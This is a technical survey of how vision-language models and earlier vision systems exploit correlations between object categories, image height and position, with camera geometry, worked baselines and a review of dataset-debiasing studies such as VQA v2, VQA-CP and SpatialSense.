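# Shortcut learning from correlations between object categories and image position in vision-language models

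## What the shortcut is and why photographs invite it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and answers in text. Many of the questions people ask it are about position, such as whether the cup is to the left of the plate, whether the lamp is above the table, or which of two chairs is nearer the camera. A model can answer some of these questions about photographs without using the layout. Sky is at the top of a picture and shoes are usually near the bottom, so a model that has learned only this can answer "lower half" for shoes and be right most of the time.

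In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the usual data because of a correlation, and fails where the correlation breaks. Shortcuts are hard to notice because they raise the score. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested VLMs on the position of one object, or the relation between two, in pictures of indoor scenes, and found that newer models do significantly better than the models of 2023. The gain could come from better use of the image or from better guesses about where things usually are, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

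### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs join a vision encoder, which processes the picture, to a language model, which produces the words. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, which first divides the image into a grid of small squares called patches. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how images reach the language model in three current model families. When they ran InternVL3, an open model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, on a single square of 448 by 448 pixels, the encoder processed a 32-by-32 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and passed 256 visual tokens to the language model. A token is a language model's unit of input, usually a word or part of one. A visual token is a list of numbers that represents a small region of the picture.

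A vision transformer processes every patch in nearly the same way regardless of its location, except for a position code that marks the patch's row and column. Without this code, the network would receive the contents of the picture but almost none of their arrangement. InternVL3 has a learned vector for each cell of the grid and adds it once, before the first layer. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, uses a rotary code. In every layer, the encoder rotates certain vectors of each patch through angles proportional to the patch's row and column, so one patch's influence on another depends on the offset between them. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, uses both methods.

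The language model then gives the visual tokens its own position numbers. Qwen2.5-VL uses separate numbers for time, height and width, while the released version of InternVL3 numbers the tokens in sequence. The content of the patches can also provide spatial information. Cui and colleagues treat this separately because a patch can carry cues to orientation, such as a printed letter that shows which way is up, regardless of its position code.

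The language model therefore receives both the layout of the picture and a question that names the objects. Training pushes the network towards the right word, whether the network guesses it from the name "shoes" or works it out from the rows where the shoes appear. Text alone is enough for some of these guesses. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, examined the captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned images from the web, and found that one can often guess the preposition without seeing the image, as in "a house above water".

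### Three kinds of question and three ways to guess

The simplest spatial questions concern absolute position, such as whether a lamp is in the upper or lower half of the picture. Relation questions concern two objects, such as whether the lamp is above or below the table. Kamath and colleagues used both forms and had the model choose between captions that differed only in the preposition. Depth questions concern the order of objects along the line of sight. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, give the example "Is the chair closer to the camera than the table?" A single photograph is flat, so the model has to infer the answer from indirect cues.

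Discussions of VLM failures often do not distinguish between three ways a model can answer such questions correctly. One is to guess position from category, using the category-position correlation, which is the tendency of a kind of object to appear in a certain part of the image, or above or below another kind. A model that does this would answer "upper" for sky, "lower" for a rug, and "above" for a lamp relative to a table.

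Using an object's height in the image to guess its distance is a separate shortcut. It relies on the height-distance correlation, the tendency of objects higher in a photograph to be farther from the camera, and requires no knowledge of what the objects are. A model can't tell from their names which of two identical chairs is farther away, but it can still pick the one higher in the frame. Min and colleagues call the resulting confusion vertical-distance entanglement.

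An answer default, which is cruder than either, is a model's tendency to prefer one answer word regardless of the objects or the image. When Kamath and colleagues inspected the failures of their 2023 models, they found that some gave the same one or two prepositions for every input. More recently, Cui and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL partly falls back on "left" when they disturb its position code.

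Two manipulations distinguish the habits, at least in their pure forms. One replaces the photograph with a uniform grey image. The other swaps the two names in a relation or depth question, which reverses the correct answer.

| Habit | What it needs | Image replaced by grey | Object names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from category | The names | Answer stays | Answer reverses |
| Distance from height | The image | No heights left to compare | Answer reverses |
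| Answer default | Neither | Answer stays | Answer stays |

Models mix these habits with actual use of the picture, so a single wrong answer rarely identifies its cause. A model that calls a rug hanging high on a wall "lower" may have relied on the object's category, or it may answer "lower" for every object. For current models, researchers have tested whether models infer distance from an object's height in the image much more directly than whether they infer position from its category, and a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

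Each of the cues is reasonable in itself. If a picture is too dark to make out, "lower half" is the best guess for where the shoes are. Cui and colleagues make the same point about depth cues, which are often valid, so following them becomes a shortcut only where the image contradicts them. A question is a consistent item if its true answer agrees with the correlation under study, and a counter item if its true answer contradicts it. Only counter items can show that a model relies on the correlation, because on consistent items the correlation also gives the right answer.

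### Gravity, surfaces and the camera

The regularities start with how objects are arranged in the world. *Statistics of high-level scene context* (Greene, 2013) describes an older proposal by the psychologist Irving Biederman and colleagues that a well-formed scene obeys five relations. One is that objects need support from a horizontal surface, and another is that each object has some probable position in its scene. Support alone puts the cup above the table and the table above the floor. Biederman's group found that people recognised objects more slowly and less accurately when a scene violated any of the five relations.

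In *Object Vision in a Structured World*, a review of research on human vision, Kaiser, Quek and colleagues (2019) divide the regularities in where objects appear into absolute ones (lamps high, carpets low) and relative ones (a lamp above a table, chairs around it). They report that people detect objects sooner in their typical places, even when the task does not depend on what the objects are. Sensitivity to typical position is therefore not unique to machines, but it becomes a problem when a model infers an object's position from where such objects usually appear instead of from the image.

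A camera has to carry these regularities into the picture, and the geometry is short. Min and colleagues derive it for a pinhole camera that stands at height $H_c$ above flat ground, with focal length $f$ and no tilt. A point on the ground at distance $Z$ lands below the centre of the image by

$$v = \frac{f H_c}{Z}$$

As $Z$ grows, $v$ shrinks towards zero, so points farther along the ground creep up towards the horizon, which lies at the centre of the image when the camera is level. That is the height-distance correlation. For a point at height $h$ above the ground, the same projection gives

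$$v = \frac{f (H_c - h)}{Z}$$

and this covers the category-position correlation as well. The sign of $v$ depends only on whether the object is lower or higher than the camera. Take a level camera at 1.5 metres with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A shoe on the floor appears 300 pixels below the centre at a distance of 5 metres and 150 pixels below it at 10 metres. A ceiling lamp at 2.5 metres appears 200 pixels above the centre at 5 metres and 100 pixels above it at 10. At every distance the shoe stays in the lower half and the lamp in the upper half.

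The correlation between height and distance reverses for objects above the camera. A ceiling lamp, for example, appears lower in the picture the farther away it is, because things above the camera descend towards the horizon as they recede. The rule "higher means farther" applies to objects on a common floor, and it usually holds in photographs because most things people photograph stand on floors, streets or tables below eye level. Min and colleagues found that items consistent with the rule far outnumber counter items in two standard depth tests.

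Tilting the camera up or down moves the horizon and can push a lamp or a shoe across the middle of the frame, which weakens the correlation between an object's category and the half of the image it appears in. With a moderate tilt, farther points on the floor still appear higher in the image. Photographs taken straight down, or with the camera on its side, disrupt both patterns.

### Measured positions of everyday things

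Greene's measurements are the most direct. Four observers, herself included, outlined and named 48,167 objects in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene, from bathrooms to forests. For each kind of object, she computed how much the position of its centre varied across the collection. The ten that varied least were carpet, desert, ceiling, exit sign, bath mat, bedspread, ocean, fan, bed and sky. Among the ten that varied most were toy, calendar, basket, pan and lighthouse. Overall, object positions varied less in outdoor scenes than in indoor ones.

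An object's typical position also changed little from one kind of scene to another. Of 17 objects that appeared often enough both indoors and outdoors to compare, only doors, windows and plants had different typical positions, and all three were higher in indoor pictures. A guess learned from one kind of photograph would therefore also work in another. Greene's measure combines horizontal and vertical variation, so it shows that carpets vary little in position but not what share of them are in the lower half of the picture. She also points out that these are statistics of photographs. A door stands on the ground both indoors and outdoors, but its height in the frame depends partly on how people take the picture.

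Such shares could be computed from the large collections that computer-vision researchers use for training and testing, because annotators have drawn a box or an outline around each object. Published summaries tend not to report them. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) adds up the outlines of three categories in COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs, and shows where each tends to appear, but only as heat maps without numbers. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes 14.6 million training boxes in 600 classes and plots the box centres for all the classes together. The centres are about as spread out as COCO's, and more spread out than those in two older collections, PASCAL and ILSVRC, whose objects cluster in the middle.

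That clustering is a separate regularity, which *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) attributes to people aiming the camera at what interests them. It helps a model find the object but doesn't favour the upper or lower half of the image. It also somewhat weakens the category shortcut, because an object in the exact centre isn't clearly in either half.

Footwear is a stock example of something found low in the frame, though these summaries include no published figure for how often it appears there. Shoes are mostly on feet, so they are at the bottom of a full-length photograph of a standing person. In *VizWiz-FewShot* (2022), a collection of photographs by people with visual impairments, person and shoe are among the ten most frequent pairs of objects, as are person and sock. A shoe photographed for sale is more likely to fill the middle of the frame, so the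 strength of the correlation depends on where the pictures come from.

### Why left and right are different

An object's category predicts its vertical position in a photograph much better than its horizontal position. The main reason is that a mirrored photograph usually still looks like one someone might have taken, whereas in an upside-down photograph, ceiling lamps stand on their cords and people hang from the pavement.

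An object's horizontal position in a photograph is $fX/Z$, where $f$ is the focal length, $X$ is the object's sideways distance from the camera's line of sight, and $Z$ is its depth. Gravity keeps shoes near the floor, but nothing comparable fixes $X$, and a photographer can step to either side. If a collection contained every picture as often as its mirror image, each category would appear on the left half the time and on the right half the time, so knowing an object's category would not help predict its side. Real collections are not perfectly symmetrical, because writing runs in one direction, traffic keeps to one side, and a laid table has the fork to the left of the plate. For most pairs of everyday objects, though, the left-right preference is weak.

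Tests of VLMs show a matching difference, though the evidence is limited. Cui and colleagues cite a study of 14 models in which left-right answers depended on the image in every capable model, while up-down answers relied largely on prior expectations. *SpatialChain* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 scored 76% on "left of" and 83% on "right of", against 93% on "in front of". It suggests that left and right require precise use of the image, whereas "in front of" can be partly inferred from how often words occur together. This is an interpretation of one model's results, and the test provides almost no evidence about up and down because it has only 12 examples of "above" and 4 of "below", compared with more than 300 each for left and right.

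Object names are therefore less likely to explain a good score on left and right than a good score on above and below. A good score on left and right does not rule out the other biases, because a model can favor the word "left" for any pair of objects.

### How much the category alone can score

The strength of the category-position correlation in a set of questions is easy to compute. A category-only baseline is a predictor that sees the object names but never the image, and gives each name its most frequent answer. Write $P(c)$ for the share of questions about category $c$, and $P(a \mid c)$ for the share of those whose true answer is $a$. The baseline's expected score is

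$$S = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\max_{a} P(a \mid c)$$

In this invented example, a test has 1,000 questions, 250 on each of four categories. Each question asks whether the object is in the upper or lower half of the picture.

| Category | Upper half | Lower half | Baseline's answer | Baseline correct | Counter items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 245 | 5 | upper | 245 | 5 |
| Ceiling lamps | 230 | 20 | upper | 230 | 20 |
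| Footwear | 25 | 225 | lower | 225 | 25 |
| Rugs | 10 | 240 | lower | 240 | 10 |
| Total | 510 | 490 | | 940 | 60 |

The category-only baseline scores 94% on this test without seeing any pictures. Counting the answers would not reveal this shortcut, because they are nearly balanced (510 "upper" and 490 "lower") and always answering "upper" scores only 51%. Balancing the answers prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the same one, but it does not prevent a model from using the object's category to guess.

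Suppose a model answers from the category on a random half of the questions and from the true position on the rest. It would get all 940 consistent items right, because both methods give the same answer there, and half of the 60 counter items. It would therefore score 97% overall but only 50% on the counter items. A second model that always uses the true position but makes random errors on 3% of the questions would also score 97% overall, and about 97% on the counter items.

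More generally, a model that uses the category on a share $q$ of the questions, and is otherwise always right, scores $1 - q(1 - S)$ overall and $1 - q$ on the counter items. With $S$ at 94%, complete reliance on the category lowers the overall score by only 6 points but reduces the score on the counter items to zero. There are only 60 counter items, so an observed score of 50% on them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 37% to 63%. A high $S$ means that a model could have passed the test by category, but it doesn't establish whether any particular model did.

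The mutual information between category and answer measures the same dependence in a different way. It is the amount by which learning the category reduces uncertainty about the answer:

$$I(A;C) = H(A) - H(A \mid C)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the entropy of the answers, their average uncertainty in bits, and $H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the category is known. Greene used the same quantity, mutual information, to measure how much information an object gives about the kind of scene it is in. In the invented test, the entropy of the answers is almost exactly 1 bit before the category is known and about 0.31 bits afterwards, so the category provides about 0.69 bits.

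The category-only baseline's score and the mutual information can disagree. Suppose "upper" were the most common answer for every category, at 95% for some and 60% for others. Knowing the category would not change the best guess, so the baseline would do no better than always answering "upper". The mutual information would still be above zero, because the probability of "upper" depends on the category.

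For relation questions, $c$ stands for an ordered pair of names, such as lamp and table. There are far more pairs than single categories, so many will occur only once in a test. A baseline fitted and scored on the same questions automatically gets these right, which inflates $S$. Greene had the same problem with scenes. Nearly a quarter of her labelled objects occurred only once, so each appeared to predict its scene perfectly, and she restricted her list of informative objects to those with at least ten instances. For a test of VLMs, it is safer to estimate the most frequent answers on one set of questions and score the baseline on another.

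## 2003 to 2020: object position as useful evidence

Before VLMs, computer vision researchers considered the typical positions of objects useful information. But most object detectors of the time treated every location and size as equally likely, as Hoiem, Efros and Hebert noted in *Putting Objects in Perspective* (2006). These detectors classified small windows of the picture one at a time, and many windows are ambiguous on their own. The paper shows a patch that most people recognise at once as a car in a street scene, because it sits on a road and is the right size for a car at that spot. In isolation, the same pixels could be a person's shoulder or a stack of books.

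### The whole scene as a clue

Antonio Torralba's contextual priming (2003) used an object's surroundings before searching for the object. *Towards Holistic Scene Understanding* (Li, Kowdle and colleagues, 2011) describes it as using the statistics of low-level features across the entire scene to prime object detection. These features are simple measurements, such as the direction and coarseness of edges, that can distinguish a street from a kitchen without identifying anything in either.

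Call this summary of the scene $g$, the object's category $o$, its location $x$ and its size $s$. The expectations that the scene provides then split into three factors:

$$p(o, x, s \mid g) = p(o \mid g)\; p(x \mid o, g)\; p(s \mid x, o, g)$$

A detector can use the scene to estimate the probability that an object is present, where to look for it, and what size to look for. In a street scene, it would expect cars, search a band below the horizon, and try smaller search windows near the top of that band.

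The middle factor is the category-position correlation conditioned on the scene $g$. Without $g$ it becomes $p(x \mid o)$, a fixed expectation about where shoes or lamps generally appear in photographs, which is all that a model answering from the category alone can use. With $g$, the expectation can change from picture to picture. For example, if the camera points downwards and the horizon is near the top of the frame, the band where cars are likely to appear also moves up.

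A longer journal version of the 2006 paper, Hoiem, Efros and Hebert's *Putting Objects in Perspective* (2008), measured how much such a summary reveals about the camera by estimating the height of the horizon from 1,280 numbers describing each picture. The average error was 5.7% of the picture's height, compared with 10.0% for always guessing the middle of the frame.

### The ground plane

Hoiem and colleagues made the link between position and size explicit with geometry. They assumed that the objects of interest stand on the ground. For a level camera at height $H_c$ with focal length $f$, the foot of an object at distance $Z$ lies $v = fH_c/Z$ below the horizon, as in the projection given earlier. An object of real height $H$ covers $h = fH/Z$ of the image from foot to top. Dividing one by the other removes both the focal length and the distance:

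$$\frac{h}{v} = \frac{H}{H_c}$$

The ratio of an object's height in the image to the distance of its foot below the horizon equals the ratio of its real height to the camera's height. In the photographs that Hoiem and colleagues used to fit their model, the most likely camera height was 1.67 metres, about eye level for an adult man. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall whose feet are 200 pixels below the horizon should then be about 204 pixels tall, with the head just above the horizon. A candidate 400 pixels tall in the same place would have to be a person 3.3 metres tall, so the detector can discount it.

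The relation is exact for a level camera and a close approximation for a slightly tilted one. It fails most seriously when an object does not rest on the ground, and it is also inaccurate when the camera is strongly tilted, as in an overhead view, or has a wide-angle lens. Hoiem and colleagues defended the assumption that objects rest on the ground by noting that people seem to make it too, since few of us notice security staff on the rooftops at a political rally unless we look for them.

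The system had to estimate the position of the horizon and the height of the camera. It started with rough prior estimates of both and combined them with the candidate detections and a map of which regions looked like ground, upright surfaces or sky. Several plausible pedestrian detections of consistent size narrowed down the viewpoint, which in turn raised or lowered the probability of each remaining candidate.

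On 422 outdoor photographs containing 923 cars and 720 pedestrians, the full model found about 20% of the objects that the detector alone had missed, at the same rate of false alarms. With a stronger detector and one false alarm allowed per photograph, the full model raised the detection rate from 57% to 66% for pedestrians and from 45% to 50% for cars.

In the 2008 version, Hoiem and colleagues added a comparison in which they replaced the viewpoint inferred from each picture with an average over all likely viewpoints. This left little more than general information about where pedestrians and cars tend to appear and how large they tend to be. The full model beat the averaged one by 8% on pedestrians and 5% on cars. If those figures are percentage points, the general information had added almost nothing to the detector's performance, and nearly all of the gain came from inferring each picture's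 viewpoint.

The geometry also caused errors. Hoiem and colleagues wrote that their system often "hallucinated" pedestrians in places where a pedestrian could have been. In one picture, repeated false detections along a building's windows shifted the estimated horizon, and the system then missed a car. When the model learned from its training photographs how common each kind of surface was, it relied too heavily on geometry, so the researchers set the frequencies equal. One explanation they offered for this overreliance was that the training photographs showed outdoor scenes of all kinds, while the test photographs showed streets in Boston.

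### A robot that searched for shoes

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to a robot that had to find shoes in a cluttered room. They had only 86 photographs of shoes to train its detector, too few for it to find distant shoes reliably, so they added two other classifiers. One identified the room as a bedroom, living room, kitchen or office, and the other labelled each pixel as ground, wall or ceiling. All three classifiers ran once on the picture and then again with all the outputs from the first run as extra input, so the shoe detector could learn that shoes are more common in living rooms than in kitchens, and on floors than on walls.

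Li and colleagues report that this made shoe detection more robust, and they show a successful example, but they give no accuracy figure for shoes. For the objects they did measure (cars, people, horses and cows), the method raised average precision, a standard detection score, from 44.4% to 45.4%. The robot's system linked shoes to the floor, which it had to locate in each picture, rather than to the bottom of the frame. That link would not have helped it find a shoe on a wall shelf, and could have made it more likely to miss one.

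### Street scenes, row by row

By 2020 neural networks had replaced hand-built scene models, and some of them included the correlation by design. Choi, Kim and Choo (2020), in *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky*, worked on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class such as road or building to every pixel. They used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from cameras on the front of cars. Because the camera always has roughly the same height and direction, the classes occupy very regular positions. Choi and colleagues cut the training pictures into horizontal thirds and counted the pixels of each class:

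| Part of the picture | Road | Building | Vegetation | Car | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 36.9% | 22.8% | 15.9% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Upper third | 0.006% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 0.6% | 0.009% |
| Middle third | 31.4% | 16.6% | 9.4% | 17.4% | 10.7% |
| Lower third | 87.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

An average picture has about 480,000 road pixels in its lower third and 38 in its upper third. A predictor that labeled every pixel "road" would be right on 37% of pixels. One that used only position, labeling the upper third "building" and the rest "road", would be right on somewhat more than half.

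Choi and colleagues measured how much a pixel's class depends on its vertical position by using entropy, which fell from 1.84 for the whole picture to an average of 1.26 within its upper, middle and lower thirds. The values match natural logarithms, so the drop is about 0.8 bits. Knowing the row helped least in the middle third, where most of the small objects are and the classes were hardest to tell apart; entropy there was 2.04, compared with 0.51 in the lower third.

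Their add-on module, HANet, let a segmentation network use this regularity. It averaged the network's features across the width of the image and reduced the resulting rows to 16. It then passed these through three small convolutional layers, which let neighbouring rows influence each other, and added a code for vertical position partway through. The module produced a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature at each height, and the main network multiplied its features by these weights. A feature that responds to road could therefore count for more near the bottom of the image and less near the top.

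Choi and colleagues report that networks with the module consistently outperformed the same networks without it on two street-scene datasets, with negligible extra computation. On Cityscapes, it gave the best result up to that time among models built on ResNet-101, a widely used image network. During training, they randomly shifted the position code by up to two of the 16 rows so that the network would tolerate different camera positions and not tie objects too closely to particular rows.

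### A depth network that followed height

A year earlier, Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) had shown in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* that a model can depend strongly on such a regularity without anyone building it in. They studied MonoDepth, a network that used a single photograph to estimate the distance at every pixel. It took no text, and the correlation was between an object's height in the image and its distance, rather than between category and position. MonoDepth was trained on KITTI, another collection of street scenes from a camera fixed to a car.

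A network could estimate a car's distance in these pictures from two cues. One is apparent size, since $Z = fH/h$ if the network has learned how tall cars are. The other is the vertical position of the point where the car touches the road, since $Z = fH_c/v$ if the road is flat and the camera's height and direction are known. The two cues agree in ordinary photographs, where a more distant car is both smaller and higher in the frame, so accuracy on them doesn't show which cue a network uses.

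Van Dijk and de Croon separated position from size by cutting cars out of KITTI images and pasting them into empty places in others, such as a free lane. They moved each car in small steps from its original distance to three times that distance, in three versions. In the control version, position and size both changed as they would in reality. Another version changed only the position, and the last changed only the size.

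| What changed | The network's estimate of distance |
|---|---|
| Position and size | Close to the correct distance |
| Position only | Slightly too far, and more variable |
| Size only | No change |

Changing only an object's size did not change MonoDepth's distance estimate. The network placed a car at the same distance even when it was shrunk to a third of its size, as long as its wheels touched the road at the same image row. Size had some influence, because the estimates became less accurate and more variable when it no longer matched position, but size alone could not produce a distance estimate.

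Relying on vertical position only works if the network can locate the horizon, and van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth only partly tracked it. In unmodified pictures, the horizon moved slightly as the car's suspension rocked the camera, but the horizon in the network's depth map moved only 0.60 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved. When they imitated a larger tilt by cropping the pictures at different heights, the figure was 0.71. The estimated distances of obstacles shifted as a result. Rolling the camera sideways had a similar effect because the network underestimated the roll angle.

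Such an error is larger for more distant objects. In the earlier example of a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a height of 1.5 metres, a car 30 metres away touches the road 50 pixels below the horizon. If the camera tips down by a little under two degrees, the whole scene moves up 30 pixels. If the network accounts for 71% of that shift, it would place the horizon about 9 pixels too low and estimate the car's distance at about 36 metres. For a car 10 metres away, the same mistake adds only about 60 centimetres.

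MonoDepth's use of vertical position also had the advantage that estimating distance from where an object meets the ground doesn't require the object's real size, as estimating it from apparent size does. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth could estimate the distance of some kinds of object that were absent from its training pictures, provided there was a strong edge where the object met the ground. Without that edge, it could miss the object altogether. When they pasted a refrigerator and a dog into a street, the depth map showed flat road in their place.

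### Whether a location prior is a fault

A prior is an expectation that someone holds before looking at the evidence. There is a good case for using one, and it starts with arithmetic. Suppose that nine shoes in ten are in the lower half of the picture. By Bayes' rule, the odds after looking are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the visual evidence:

$$\frac{p(\text{low} \mid \text{image})}{p(\text{high} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{p(\text{image} \mid \text{low})}{p(\text{image} \mid \text{high})} \times \frac{p(\text{low})}{p(\text{high})}$$

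In a dark photograph, a vague shape might favour the upper half by 3 to 1. The prior favours the lower half by 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 3 to 1 for the lower half. Someone who ignored the prior would answer "upper" and be wrong in three out of four such cases. In a clear photograph, the visual evidence might favour the upper half by 1,000 to 1. The prior would then hardly matter, because the combined odds would still be more than 100 to 1 for the upper half. On this view, a system performs worse if it discards information about where shoes usually are.

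Human vision also adapts to typical positions. Kaiser and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment that measured activity in an area that responds to objects. Researchers could use this activity to identify what a person was seeing more accurately when a lamp or a carpet appeared in its usual part of the visual field. Other recordings found the effect within the first 140 milliseconds, which suggests that it is part of early perception rather than a later guess. Kaiser and colleagues propose that sharper responses to objects in their usual places reduce the competition for limited processing among the many objects in a scene.

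However, the comparison with people has limits. In these experiments, an object's typical location helped people detect or recognise it, whereas a VLM that takes the category shortcut infers the location from the object's name. People also adjust their use of height to the scene. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment in which objects lower in the visual field looked farther away when the background resembled a ceiling. This is the reverse of the usual effect, and is correct for a ceiling.

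Hoiem's group, Choi's group, and van Dijk and de Croon all found that a prior learned from one set of cameras and places can be wrong for another. A fixed prior may be the most efficient solution for a car whose camera never moves. If someone mounts the same network on a taller vehicle, the prior no longer holds, and no one could have learned this from the old test scores. Van Dijk and de Croon argued for studying what depth networks learn because a good test score shows that a network works on the test cases but doesn't guarantee that it will work on unexpected ones. Min and colleagues have since found the same reliance on height in the image in VLMs.

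The prior limits what a test can establish, though it is not itself a fault. The detectors of 2006 were built to find cars and pedestrians in ordinary photographs, so a prior that raised the detection rate improved them. Spatial questions usually test whether a VLM can perceive where something is, so the test has to distinguish an answer that the picture supports from one that the prior alone would have produced. Van Dijk and de Croon did this for depth by changing one cue and holding the other constant. For category and position, the equivalent is a counter item, such as a shoe in the upper half of the frame. The photograph has to be clear, because in a dark one a system that weighs the evidence correctly may also answer "lower", and a wrong answer would not show that it had ignored the picture.

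## 2017 to 2022: spatial questions solved from object names

Much of what researchers know about how models guess answers without using the image comes from visual question answering, a task that covers far more than position. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined the task as giving an accurate answer to an ordinary-language question about an image. Its dataset contained about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million human answers.

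The likely answer to many of these questions could be guessed without the image. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the images, so they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless the image contained one.

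As in the invented test with skies and shoes, making the answers equally common across the dataset would not have helped, because they had to vary for each question separately. The answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, while the answer to "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time.

### Two pictures for each question

Goyal's group therefore looked for a second picture for every question. Crowd workers saw the question, its original answer and the 24 pictures most similar to the original, as measured by a neural network. They had to pick a picture for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. In the resulting dataset, VQA v2, a model that doesn't use the pictures gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair, so it must get at least one wrong.

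The method worked least well where the correlation was strongest. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, in some cases because the exception, such as a banana that isn't yellow, is rare. A search of ordinary photographs for shoes near the top of the frame would have the same problem.

Goyal and colleagues trained several models on the old dataset and tested them on both the old and new ones. The accuracy of a model given only the question fell from 48.2% on the old dataset to 41.4% on the new one. The best full model, which had won the 2016 competition on the original dataset, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. The two other full models each lost nearly 7 points, about as much as the question-only model. Similar losses would be expected if the full models had been using the same guesses, but the new pictures were also chosen for their similarity to the old ones, so some of the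 loss could come from harder visual distinctions.

One of the full models answered both halves correctly for only 13.5% of pairs. For 59.9%, it gave the same answer to both halves, even though people had answered them differently. Training on the balanced VQA v2 dataset raised the share of pairs it got right to 17.7% and lowered the share with identical answers to 49.4%.

### Reversing the usual answers

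A model trained on VQA v2 could still benefit from guesses that worked after the pairing, because the training and test questions had similar answers. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the same data to remove that advantage. They grouped questions that shared their opening words and their answer, and assigned each group to either training or testing. If questions beginning "What sport is" with the answer "tennis" went into training, none appeared in the test. The training set of the new arrangement, VQA-CP ("changing priors"), still contained nearly all the words in the test questions, so unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain a fall in scores.

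Every model tested was much less accurate on VQA-CP. On the version built from the original dataset, the 2016 competition winner fell from 61.0% to 34.4%, and a widely used model called SAN fell from 55.9% to 26.9%. SAN beat a more modular network on the original split but lost to it on VQA-CP, so scores on the original split were a poor guide to which model depended less on the usual answers.

Agrawal and colleagues then built GVQA, a model with one component to recognise what was in the relevant part of the picture and another to decide what kind of answer the question called for, such as a colour. It scored 39.2% on VQA-CP, 12 points above SAN, but about 5 points below SAN on the original split. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 64.7% and SAN 35.3%. On questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number, GVQA scored 24.9% and SAN 24.7%.

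A method could score well on VQA-CP without using the image any better. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) points out that the test answers were roughly the inverse of the training answers. If "no" was the usual answer to a type of question in training, "yes" was usually right in the test, so a method could gain by avoiding the familiar answer. Most published methods relied on knowing how the split had been made, and many researchers used the test set to choose between versions of their models. Even a method that drew its answers at random beat the best published results on some types of question.

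VQA-CP can therefore expose a model that repeats its training answers, but a model that passes may not have used the image. The same would be true of a position test in which every shoe was in the upper half of the frame. A model could pass by learning to answer with the opposite of the usual position, which is as much a shortcut as answering with the usual one.

### Spatial relations and an adversary

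The names of two objects are often enough to guess how they are related. *Neural Motifs* (2017) studied scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture and the relations between them. Its simple baseline detected the objects, then predicted their relation from how often each relation occurred between objects of those kinds in the training data. When the two objects' boxes were also required to overlap, this baseline beat the best earlier models by 1.4 points of mean recall, which measures how many of the annotated relations a system finds.

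*SpatialSense* (Yang, Russakovsky and Deng, 2019) examined spatial relations specifically. In Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs, 66% of all spatial relations were "on", as were 89% of those involving a table. Yang and colleagues trained one small network on only the object names and another on only the coordinates of the objects' boxes. Each network had to choose which of nine relations held between two objects. VRD in the table is an older collection of annotated relations.

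| Dataset | Names only | Boxes only |
|---|---|---|
| VRD | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Visual Genome | 76.0% | 65.3% |
| SpatialSense | 39.8% | 43.4% |

A predictor that always answered "on" would score about 66% on Visual Genome, if the sample had the same mix of relations as the whole collection. The 76% reached by knowing the object names is perhaps 10 points better than that, and knowing the boxes added nothing. Much of the apparent correlation between names and relations therefore comes from how common "on" is, which a model could exploit equally well by answering "on" by default.

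SpatialSense, the dataset in the last row, came from adversarial crowdsourcing, in which people look for examples that a particular program gets wrong. Each annotator picked one of eight photographs and was asked for either a true or a false relation. The annotator clicked on two objects, typed their names and chose one of nine relations, such as "under" or "behind". The program then predicted whether the statement was true, using only the names, the relation and the positions of the two clicks. If the prediction was wrong, other workers checked the statement and drew boxes around the objects. Otherwise, the annotator saw which cue had led to the correct prediction and had to try again.

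Annotators produced counter items by hand. Depending on the task, they had to find a true but unexpected statement or invent a false but believable one, such as "stove on fridge". Yang and colleagues periodically retrained the program so that annotators could not keep exploiting the same weakness. The final dataset has 17,498 statements about 11,569 images, with equal numbers of true and false statements for each relation.

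The SpatialSense team also collected a similar dataset without the adversary to measure its effect. When judging statements true or false, the names-only network scored 69.2% on that dataset and 56.4% on an equally large sample of SpatialSense. The boxes-only network's score fell less, from 71.3% to 65.2%. The adversary had weakened both cues without eliminating either. It could only work against cues that it used itself, so it would not have filtered out statements that were easy to guess from the background of the photograph.

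### What the baselines say about other models

On all of SpatialSense, the names-only network scored 60.1% and the boxes-only network scored 68.8%. Five full models, which also saw the image, scored between 66.3% and 71.3%. A weighted average of the names-only and boxes-only networks scored 71.1%, 0.2 percentage points below the best full model. People scored 94.6%.

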